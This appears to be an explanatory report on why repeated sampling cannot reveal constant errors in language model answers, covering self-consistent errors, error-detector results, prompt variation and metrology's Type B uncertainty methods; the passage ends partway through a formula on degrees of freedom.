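# Estimating systematic error in language model beliefs when repeated sampling shows none

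## What a model's belief is and why repeated sampling misses a constant error

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A popular way to find its wrong answers is to ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. Disagreement is a good warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Similarly, weighing the same bag of flour repeatedly won't reveal that a kitchen scale always reads five grams heavy. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a method for estimating such constant errors without repetition, but it is much less clear whether the method works on language model beliefs.

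In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo asked the question 20 times, with the randomness in the model's output switched on, and no answer recommended driving. The reasons varied. Across all the failed answers in Jo's experiment, most treated the question as one about distance, some added that walking saves fuel, and about a tenth acknowledged that the car must get to the car wash but still recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows two other models, Gemini and DeepSeek, giving the same advice for 50 metres.

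Someone who had never heard of a car wash could learn from Jo's 20 answers that the model reliably recommends walking, but not that the advice is bad.

### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Dixon (2026) calculates the probability of a complete phrase this way in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*.

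Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how much chance enters the picking. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a model is choosing between only two tokens whose scores differ by 2, it picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. As temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. Temperature never makes the lower-scoring token more likely than the other at any one step, though an unusual early pick can change the rest of the answer. Runs can differ slightly even at temperature zero. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) mentions hardware rounding errors as one cause.

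Resampling means asking the same model the same question many times with this random variation in its output. One should compare the meanings of the answers, since the wording will differ anyway. In a medical example from Dixon, one prompt leads a model to put 45% on "urgent review" and 15% on "immediate escalation", while a reworded prompt with the same information leads to 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their combined probability is 60% both times.

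### A working definition of belief

A model's belief, as used here, is an answer it gives stably under ordinary conditions with no incentive to answer otherwise. This definition assumes nothing about consciousness. It follows *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), where identifying lies first required a definition of belief. The paper defines a model's "default belief" as the stance that its normal assistant persona expresses consistently when it has no reason to lie, and checks consistency by drawing five answers to each question at temperature 1.

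Some evidence supports using the word "belief" for language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden quantity, which they infer from a model's answers and interpret as a degree of belief, lets an observer predict the model's answers to new prompts. They concluded that belief is a useful description for highly capable models. Dixon is more reserved and claims no access to a model's "true belief". The working definition is compatible with either view because it concerns only what the model stably answers. It also doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether anything inside the model, such as a pattern that a classifier could read from its internal activity, should be called a belief.

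Under this definition, an answer counts as a belief only if it stays stable under resampling, so resampling cannot show that a belief is wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the model's answer disagreed with the facts, because they wanted cases where a model demonstrably has the right answer and contradicts it in role-play. Those discarded questions are the relevant ones for estimating the error in a model's beliefs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such stable wrong answers self-consistent errors, and they found them in ordinary trivia and science questions. Their stricter test requires all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 to match, in meaning, the answer the model gives at temperature zero.

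Any finite check of stability is approximate. An answer that a model gives 80% of the time will pass a five-sample check about one time in three. Jo's result of zero out of 20 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that recommends driving up to 14% of the time. More samples would give a tighter estimate of how often the model recommends driving, but they wouldn't show whether driving is right.

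"Ordinary conditions" is the vaguest part of the definition. When Jo gave the model an expert role and told it to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result in order, 17 of 20 answers recommended driving. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeats the experiment on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model answered correctly in 100 of 100 samples with the four-step instruction alone, but in 0 of 20 when the same instruction was inside a longer production prompt. So a belief depends on both the model and how it is asked. For the car wash, it seems fair to treat the bare question as ordinary, but someone who deploys a model behind a long prompt should treat that prompt as ordinary.

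### A constant error and a random one

It is easiest to see what resampling does when the answer is a number. Let θ be the true value and y_k the model's k-th answer. Then write

y_k = θ + b + ε_k

where b is the same in every repetition and ε_k changes from one repetition to the next, with an average of zero. The terms for these two parts come from metrology, where the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the standard handbook. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) distinguishes random error, which shows up as variation between repeated observations, from systematic error, also known as bias. Here ε_k is the random error, the part that shrinks when one averages the answers, and b is the systematic error, the part that survives averaging.

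The mean of n answers is ȳ = θ + b + ε̄, where ε̄ is the mean of the random errors. As n grows, ε̄ tends to zero and ȳ tends to θ + b. It does not tend to θ. To judge how precise the mean is, one computes the standard deviation s of the answers,

s² = Σ (y_k − ȳ)² / (n − 1)

and, if the repetitions are independent, the standard error of the mean is s/√n. But y_k − ȳ equals ε_k − ε̄, because θ and b are in both terms and cancel. The constant error drops out before anyone has calculated anything, so a standard error of this kind would come out the same whether b were zero or a million.

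If the true value is 100 and a model's answers have a constant error of b = 5 and a standard deviation of s = 2, the mean of n = 100 samples will land close to 105, with a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2. An interval of two standard errors either side will run from about 104.6 to 105.4, and the true value will be about 25 standard errors from the mean. With 10,000 samples, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the distance grows to about 250 standard errors. The typical total error, √(b² + s²/n), is about 5.39 for a single answer, 5.004 for the mean of 100 and just over 5 for the mean of 10,000. It barely falls because more samples reduce only the random error and leave the constant error unchanged.

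Piratla and colleagues report real answers that follow this pattern. They asked a Gemini model in what year Lake Fucino was declared drained (the correct answer is 1878). The model gave 1875 ± 5 at temperature 1 and 1870 ± 0 at temperature zero, so the setting with no spread had the larger error. The same thing happened with the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation that dates from 1992. The model gave 1991.7 ± 8.4 at its default temperature and 1986 ± 0 at zero. These cases also show that b is constant only for a given setup and may change with the temperature or the prompt.

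The same experiments are decent evidence that averaging helps. When a model answers a question worse in one language than in another, Piratla and colleagues estimate that the gap comes from random variation for 90 to 95% of questions, and combining ten answers closes much of it. However, they measure bias in one language against the same model's answers in the language of the source, so a mistake that the model makes in every language would not count as bias.

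Most questions have answers in words, which can't be subtracted, but the error can still be split into bias and variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error over repeated samples this way and uses the variance share of the total as a measure of incoherence. A share of zero means that any errors the model makes are consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) criticises this measure and works out both parts for the case where each sample picks one option. The variance part is roughly proportional to 1 − p_m, where p_m is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer. The bias part is roughly proportional to p_m − p_q, where p_q is the share that give the correct answer. The samples are enough to calculate p_m, but calculating p_q also requires knowing which answer is correct. If all 20 car wash answers say "walk", then p_m = 1 and the variance is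 zero, while the bias is zero if "walk" is correct and as large as possible if it is wrong.

### Why more samples cannot help

The cancellation of b in the formula for s might look like a weakness of that formula, which a cleverer statistic could avoid. It isn't. The argument goes through for every statistic:

1. Resampling yields a list of answers, y_1 to y_n, and nothing else. They all come from one distribution, that of the model's answers to this question.
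2. In the equation y_k = θ + b + ε_k, the true value and the constant error affect that distribution only through their sum, θ + b.
3. Add any amount c to θ and take the same c away from b. The sum is unchanged, so the distribution of answers is unchanged.
4. Even an unlimited number of samples can reveal no more than the distribution.
5. Therefore no number of samples can distinguish the pair (θ, b) from the pair (θ + c, b − c), whatever c is.

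Statisticians say that the constant error b is not identified in such a case. For example, a model with a constant error of 5 on a quantity whose true value is 100 produces the same answers as a model with no constant error on a quantity whose true value is 105. A procedure that uses only the answers cannot distinguish the two cases. An estimate of 5 for the error is wrong in the second case, and an estimate of 2.5 is wrong by 2.5 in both. The same is true for a constant error of any size, so samples alone put no upper limit on b.

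The premise most open to attack is that θ and b enter only through their sum. Models often vary their answers more when they are wrong, so the spread of the answers can carry information about b, and many error detectors rely on this. But learning how spread relates to error requires questions with known answers, which is information from outside the samples. Spread is also least useful for beliefs, because the definition of a belief already selects for answers with little or no spread. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes the limiting case for semantic entropy, a measure of how far sampled answers differ in meaning. Five identical wrong answers score zero, as do five identical right ones, because the measure only compares the model's answers with each other.

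A Bayesian would start with some prior knowledge of both the model's constant error, b, and the true value, θ. Suppose the two priors are normal and independent, with standard deviations of 5 for b and 10 for θ. Infinitely many samples would then determine θ + b exactly, but would reduce the standard deviation for b only from 5 to about 4.5. Even that small reduction depends on the prior knowledge of θ.

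Consistency between different questions can expose some constant errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability judgements obey the law of total probability, which says that the chance of X must equal the chance of X with Y plus the chance of X without Y. It models the amount by which a judgement breaks the law as r_ik = μ_i + e_ik, a fixed offset for item i plus noise from wording k. This equation has the same form as the earlier one, but here the offset can be estimated because the correct value is known to be zero under the laws of probability. The test cannot detect judgements that are fully consistent with each other but all wrong, so the paper measures error against the truth separately.

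Changing the wording is similar. If one prompt yields "walk" every time and another yields "drive" every time, an observer who knows nothing about cars can tell that at least one answer is wrong, but telling which one requires knowledge of cars. Jo followed up each failed answer by asking how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and 95% of the failed answers to the bare question were then corrected. But the follow-up question almost contains the answer, and only someone who already knew the answer would have thought to ask it.

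Information about b must come from something other than the repeated answers. JCGM accept the same limit for instruments, where an unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error of a result but cannot be included in its stated uncertainty. Once someone recognises the effect, they can correct for it and estimate the correction's uncertainty, often by Type B evaluation, which uses sources other than the statistics of repeated observations. For language models, there are six possible sources. Bias audits change a feature of the question that should not affect the answer. Reference answers can be used if one can estimate their own chance of being wrong. Held-out ground truth consists of correct answers, kept out of training, for a sample of the questions the model will face. Provenance checks examine where a belief came from. Probes are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity.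 The sixth source is comparison with the answers of other models.

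## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

One question that Tan and colleagues put to language models was which widely used structural metal is the lightest. The correct answer is magnesium, but the model answered aluminium, as did all 15 further samples. Another question was which moon appears when the Earth is between the moon and the sun, and the repeated answer was a new moon instead of a full one. Many blogs call aluminium the lightest structural metal, so the first error may come from the training text. The second looks like a mix-up of two related terms.

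Resampling can't expose errors like these, but someone with an answer key can count them.

### How common the errors are

Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of questions with known answers, TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science). They recorded each model's answer at temperature zero and had Llama 3.1 70B grade it against the answer key. A manual check of 300 grades found one disagreement. They then put each wrong answer through the 15-sample test described earlier, using a language-inference model to check whether the answers were equivalent, meaning that each entailed the other. If even one sample differed, they classed the error as inconsistent.

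A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will fail this strict test more often than not, so the counts leave out many errors that a model makes almost every time.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while self-consistent errors on SciQ stayed level or rose slightly with size. On TriviaQA, the smallest Llama made 23,560 inconsistent and 1,124 self-consistent errors, and the largest made 8,165 and 3,819. The number of self-consistent errors didn't rise steadily with size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama made 4,831, more than the 70-billion-parameter one, and the Qwen count peaked at 6,531 for the 7-billion-parameter model before settling near 5,000. But self-consistent errors clearly rose as a share of all errors, from 5% for the smallest Llama to 32% for the largest, and from 7% to 29% for Qwen. Resampling could therefore find a smaller share of the errors that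 the larger models made.

### Why semantic entropy misses them

Semantic entropy is probably the best-known way to turn resampling into an error detector. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Ask the model the same question K times.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Calculate each cluster's share of the samples, p_k = (number of answers in cluster k) / K.
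4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p_k log p_k.
5. Divide by log K, the highest value possible, to get a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, of ten sampled answers, six are magnesium, three are aluminium and one is titanium. Then H is about 0.90 (with natural logarithms) and the score is 0.39, which suggests that the model is unsure. If all ten answers are the same metal, the score is zero, whichever metal it is.

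To see how much this matters, Tan and colleagues built separate test sets for the two types of error, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ are typical:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
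|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how AUROC is calculated. If every self-consistent error scores zero, a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also score zero, so 0.46 would mean that about 92% of the right answers had no spread either. AUROCs slightly above 0.5, which occurred in two of the eight combinations of model and question collection, are possible because the detector draws ten fresh samples, and these sometimes disagree. *Hallucination as Commitment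 Failure* (2026) points out that the original work on semantic entropy explicitly set confidently wrong answers aside as a separate phenomenon.

Detectors that never compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because the definition of these errors doesn't force such detectors to fail. Tan and colleagues' probe, a small neural network that takes as input the model's internal activity at the last token of the answer, held up best. Its AUROCs on self-consistent errors were between 0.75 and 0.86 across four models, but it did worse when its training questions came from the other collection. Training it also requires answers already marked right or wrong.

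A cross-model probe, which adds a second model, worked better. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe reads the second model's internal activity. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second models that helped most were large and came from a different family than the first. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen raised the AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.871, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.951.

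Tan and colleagues tried this because models seldom shared their self-consistent errors. Between 5.4% and 28.7% of Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors recurred in another model, with the highest share in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. But an error counted as shared only if the second model also repeated it in every sample. If the second model answered aluminium in 14 of 15 samples, the error would not have counted, so these figures understate how often two models make the same mistake.

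### Newer measurements

All of these models are from 2024. The newer evidence points the same way, but none of it covers the strongest models of late 2026.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of the high-confidence errors made by instruction-tuned models persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers with a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

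*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) mostly examines when agreement is a usable sign of correctness. It analyses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from models answering GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's samples reached that level of agreement less often, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of the cases where they did. Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Some of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, so part of this error isn't the models' own.

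Models that reason at length before answering also repeat wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide, typically by 0.13. But it also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Greater size had the same two effects in the older models.

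The simplest explanation for why wrong samples agree is that the model has a fixed preference for one wrong answer, and each sample is an independent draw from that lopsided distribution. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement this explains. For each question, they estimated the model's accuracy and its preferred wrong answers from some runs, simulated independent draws with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement in a run they had left out. They looked only at runs in which the majority was wrong.

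For five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement. With Ding's data for the GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME. Letting the preference differ from run to run more than accounted for the rest. The preference may have varied because Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, and a new prompt can shift it. But this is a guess, because the open-weight models all ran under one fixed procedure and the GPT-4.1 models did not, so the data can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

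A fixed preference is the constant error of the previous section in another form.

### Is a more consistent model safer?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give a reason to hesitate before choosing the more consistent of two models with similar accuracy. They test consistency by asking a model to produce something and then asking the same model to judge it, which is different from checking whether its answers agree under resampling. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers the rewritten question. They ran 12 such tests on ten models and 491 concepts.

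They then compared the scores with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher consistency reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimate that a model with a consistency score 0.1 higher has roughly 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

This is suggestive evidence at best. The relationship holds between models, of which there are only ten. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The link also weakened a lot without one of the 12 tests, which checks whether a model endorses its own incompletely reasoned answers. A model that tends to say yes to everything would score as consistent and might also approve bad medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. Still,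 the result doesn't support the idea that consistency makes a model safe.

### What repeated runs can buy

Repetition does have a use, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured its limit. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts, with an automatic judge deciding whether each program worked. The variance of a model's average score is

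Var(score) = (σ_q² + w/R) / N

where N is the number of problems, R is the number of runs per problem, σ_q² is the variance between problems in the chance of passing, and w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only w/R. So even infinitely many runs can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + w/σ_q² compared with a single run.

For the median model, this factor was 1.34, which means that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14%. For the model that gained the most, the interval would narrow by 23%. The gains are limited because about 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs, either all passes or all failures. They would be larger at a temperature above the 0.3 used here, or with more problems of medium difficulty.

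Zhou and colleagues cite Miller (2024), who had already derived error bars for evaluations by treating repeated answers to one question as a cluster instead of as independent data. Ignoring the clusters made intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

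### Changing the prompt, the options and the pipeline

Weighing the same bag of flour on five scales might reveal that one reads heavy. Laboratories routinely check for this kind of error by changing the instrument, the operator or the method. Researchers can do the same with a language model by changing the wording, the order of the options or the software around the model.

To see what this achieves, split the constant error into two parts. For sample k under wording v,

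y_vk = θ + b₀ + b_v + ε_vk

where b_v changes with the wording and averages zero over all suitable wordings, while b₀ is the same under all of them. Under a single wording, b_v looks constant and stays hidden. Across several wordings, it shows up as disagreement. Suppose b_v has a standard deviation of 4 and the sampling noise has one of 2. Then 100 samples under one wording have a standard error of 0.2, while 100 samples spread evenly over 20 wordings have one of about 0.92. The second figure is larger because it includes an error that the first one missed. Neither includes b₀.

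When Ding shuffled the options of 48 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%. Its majority answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Much of the apparent confidence in an answer was a tendency to choose certain letters. These figures are rough because there were only 48 questions, but the effect is too large to ignore.

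In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that average accuracy can stay stable despite such changes. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat stayed near 35% when they shuffled the options, but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed. On a question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B picked different drugs depending on the order of the options, which exposed its error. The instruction-tuned version picked tetracycline every time, which is wrong and carries known risks in pregnancy, so changing the order did not expose its error.

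Free-text answers can also change when a question is reworded. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded trivia and factual questions without hinting at the answers, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. With ten rewordings per question, 62% of wrong answers became right under at least one variant. This is weak evidence that rewording corrects errors, because some of these answers would have varied under plain resampling too, and a model with a one-in-ten chance of answering correctly would be right at least once in ten independent tries 65% of the time. The median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was only 17% for Gemma 3 12B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Someone without the answer key would see a clear majority for a wrong answer and a few other answers, one of them correct.

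The sampling temperature also affects which errors seem constant. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that in 16 to 47% of wrong outputs, depending on the model, the right answer had a probability of at least 20% at the decisive step. If there are only two candidate answers, a 20% chance at temperature 1 becomes about 6% at temperature 0.5, and there is then about a 40% chance that none of 15 samples gives the right answer. So some of the errors that pass Tan and colleagues' test would probably look unstable at a higher temperature.

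The largest hidden error may come from outside the model under test. Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge, and Messing (2026) measured how much results depend on the judge, the prompt and other choices in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In tests of safety and political ideology ratings, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than standard errors that included variation from these choices. For the safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, all prompt effects together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. There is therefore no general rule about which condition to vary, and Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out.

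More data can make the usual 95% intervals less likely to contain the true value. Messing took comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response, and had language models judge them instead. With one judge and one prompt, the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, because they had narrowed around the wrong number. Intervals that allowed for differences between judges and prompts contained it at least 95% of the time. But the "true value" here was the average over three judges and five prompts, so it would include any error common to all of them. Messing says that outside data is needed to determine whether the judges are correct.

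### Errors that still do not move

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors stayed the same under every prompt they tried. On Med-HALT, far more errors changed. Misconceptions may be especially stable, which would fit the aluminium example, but the difference may also come from how the prompts were varied. Ganesh and colleagues reordered the answer options on Med-HALT, but on TruthfulQA they reordered only the worked examples before the question, which may be a gentler change. Their models are also old, with Llama 3 the most recent.

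GPT-4.1 is a more recent example. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, it was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though each person wrote their own prompts. Usually only two or three people tried each question, so more prompts might have changed some of these answers.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 38% of wrong answers never became right under any variant. In nearly all of these, 36% of all wrong answers, the model never expressed doubt either. Kim and colleagues treat the 36% as an upper limit on the knowledge that the model can't reach, because further rewordings can only lower the figure. When they added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors that stayed both wrong and confident under every condition dropped to 4%. The model admitted doubt at least once in all the other cases that stayed wrong. Detectors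 based on uncertainty missed half of the errors in the remaining 4%.

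## Type B evaluation: how metrology estimates uncertainty without repetition

Laboratories have to state an uncertainty even when an instrument gives the same reading every time, but for a long time they had no agreed method. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to find one. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and JCGM report that almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure but didn't agree on which. In 1980 a working group from 11 laboratories wrote a short recommendation, INC-1. The committee approved it in 1981 and, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, later asked for a detailed guide. That guide is the JCGM handbook cited earlier, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM).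 Its present form dates from 1995, with minor corrections in 2008, and is still the standard. The amendment JCGM drafted in 2025 concerns non-linear measurement models.

Before INC-1, laboratories often overstated their uncertainties to be safe. They also kept random and systematic uncertainties apart, with different rules for each. Under INC-1, a laboratory estimates a realistic standard deviation for every component and combines them all in the same way.

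### What A and B mean

INC-1 groups the components of an uncertainty by how their values are estimated. Type A evaluation is the statistical analysis of a series of observations, and Type B evaluation is any other method. Both produce a standard uncertainty, u, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation.

For a Type B evaluation, JCGM suggests using earlier measurements, general knowledge of the instruments and materials, manufacturers' specifications, calibration certificates and the uncertainties of handbook data. The entry *Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty* in JCGM's official vocabulary adds limits deduced from personal experience and information about drift.

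INC-1 warns that Types A and B don't simply correspond to "random" and "systematic", although *Modelling of measuring systems* (2024) reads them that way. Suppose a kitchen scale reads heavy, and a technician weighs a reference weight 15 times to find out by how much. The scatter of those readings gives a Type A uncertainty for a systematic effect. Someone who takes a single reading and looks up the scale's usual scatter in the manual has made a Type B evaluation of a random effect. Like the 15 weighings, scoring a language model on a random sample of questions with known answers is a Type A evaluation, even though the aim is to learn about a constant error.

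The same error can also change from random to systematic. When a laboratory calibrates a weight by averaging noisy readings, a little random error remains in the average. Once the laboratory prints that average on a certificate, the remaining error shifts every measurement made with the weight by the same amount. For this reason, JCGM classifies methods of evaluation rather than the errors themselves.

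### From information to a standard uncertainty

A Type B evaluation starts with a probability distribution that describes what one knows about a quantity, and takes its standard deviation as the standard uncertainty. The GUM has rules for the common cases.

The easiest case is when someone else has already evaluated the uncertainty. A certificate for a one-kilogram steel weight gives an uncertainty of 240 µg "at the three standard deviation level", so u is 240/3 = 80 µg. If a certificate gives a 99% interval instead, one assumes a normal distribution and divides the half-width by 2.58. For a standard resistor with a 99% interval of ±129 µΩ, u is 129/2.58 = 50 µΩ.

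Sometimes the only source is a person's judgement. In one of JCGM's examples, a machinist thinks there is a 50% chance that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.67 standard deviations of its centre, so the standard uncertainty u is the interval's half-width, 0.04 mm, divided by 0.67, or about 0.06 mm.

In other cases one knows only the limits. A handbook gives the thermal expansion coefficient of copper as 16.52 × 10⁻⁶ per °C and adds that the error should not exceed 0.40 × 10⁻⁶. With no reason to prefer one value within the limits to another, one treats them all as equally likely. This is a rectangular distribution, and if its half-width is a, its variance is

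u² = ∫ x² · (1/2a) dx, from −a to a, = a²/3

so u = a/√3, or 0.23 × 10⁻⁶ for copper. If values near the middle are likelier, a triangular distribution is more realistic, and u = a/√6. In *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, Taylor and Kuyatt (1994) recommend the rectangular distribution as a reasonable default when there is no other information.

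The same half-width can therefore lead to quite different uncertainties:

| What one knows about the interval ±a | Distribution | u | u if a = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the value with probability 1/2 | normal | 1.48a | 0.59 |
| Contains the value with probability 2/3 | normal | a | 0.40 |
| Certainly contains the value | rectangular | a/√3 | 0.23 |
| Certainly contains the value, probably near the middle | triangular | a/√6 | 0.16 |
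| Almost certainly (99.7%) contains the value | normal | a/3 | 0.13 |

Among the last three rows, the choice of shape changes u by a factor of at most 1.7. Mistaking a fifty-fifty interval for a certain one makes u too small by a factor of 2.6. So knowing how likely the value is to lie within the limits is usually more important than getting the shape of the distribution right.

The rectangular rule also applies to readings that never vary. If a scale displays whole grams, any weight within half a gram of the displayed number produces the same reading. The half-width is 0.5 g, so u is 0.5/√3 = 0.29 g, even if a thousand readings are identical. This estimate comes entirely from knowing how the display works.

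### Combining the components

Usually a result depends on several quantities, y = f(x₁, …, x_N), each with its own standard uncertainty. If they are independent, the combined standard uncertainty u_c is

u_c² = Σ c_i² u_i²

where c_i = ∂f/∂x_i is the change in the result per unit change in x_i. This is the familiar root sum of squares. It makes no difference whether a given u_i came from a Type A or a Type B evaluation.

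The JCGM illustrates this with a digital voltmeter. The average of several readings is 0.928571 V, and their scatter gives a Type A uncertainty of 12 µV. The voltmeter was last calibrated 20 months earlier. For that length of time since calibration, the manufacturer specifies an accuracy of 14 parts per million of the reading plus 2 parts per million of the one-volt range, or about 13 + 2 = 15 µV. Treating this as the half-width of a rectangular distribution gives a Type B uncertainty of 15/√3 = 8.7 µV. The combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 µV.

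Taking four times as many readings would halve the 12 µV and reduce the total to about 10.5 µV, but more readings could never bring the total below 8.7 µV.

When there are more components, laboratories list them in a table called an uncertainty budget. In a NIST example, the total uncertainty in the length of an end gauge, a metal block used as a length standard, is 34 nm. The largest component, 25 nm, comes from the calibration of the standard gauge used for comparison, and the next largest, 16.6 nm, from a possible difference in temperature between the two gauges. The scatter of the repeated observations contributes only 5.8 nm. Removing it entirely would reduce the total from 33.8 to 33.3 nm, so this laboratory would gain more from a better calibration or thermometer than from more readings.

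The root sum of squares assumes that the errors in the inputs are independent. If they aren't, one has to add a covariance term:

u_c² = Σ c_i² u_i² + 2 Σ_{i<j} c_i c_j u_i u_j r_ij

Here r_ij is the correlation between the errors in inputs i and j, from −1 to 1. Suppose a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 Ω, and connects them in series. If the standard is slightly off, all ten are off by the same amount in the same direction. Every correlation is 1, so the uncertainties add up to 1 Ω. Leaving out the covariance term would give 0.32 Ω. Subtracting one resistor's resistance from another's, however, cancels the shared error.

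A laboratory can also count an effect twice. Suppose the laboratory with the voltmeter believes that room temperature adds an uncertainty of 5 µV. If the temperature varied during the readings, its effect is already included in the scatter that produced the 12 µV, and adding a separate 5 µV would count it again. If the temperature stayed at one unknown value throughout, the scatter doesn't include the effect, and the laboratory should add the 5 µV. JCGM's general rule is to add a Type B component only to the extent that the effect did not contribute to the observed variation. Likewise, someone who has sampled a language model across many wordings shouldn't add a separate component for wording.

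### How sure one is of the uncertainty

Multiplying u_c by a coverage factor k gives the half-width of an interval that probably contains the true value. For a normal distribution, k = 2 gives about 95% coverage. But this assumes u_c is known exactly, which is rarely true when the uncertainty is estimated by judgment.

Statisticians handle the same problem for repeated observations with degrees of freedom, ν. The average of n observations has n − 1 of them, and the fewer there are, the larger k must be. JCGM extend the idea to judgement with the formula

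ν ≈ ½ (Δu/u)⁻²

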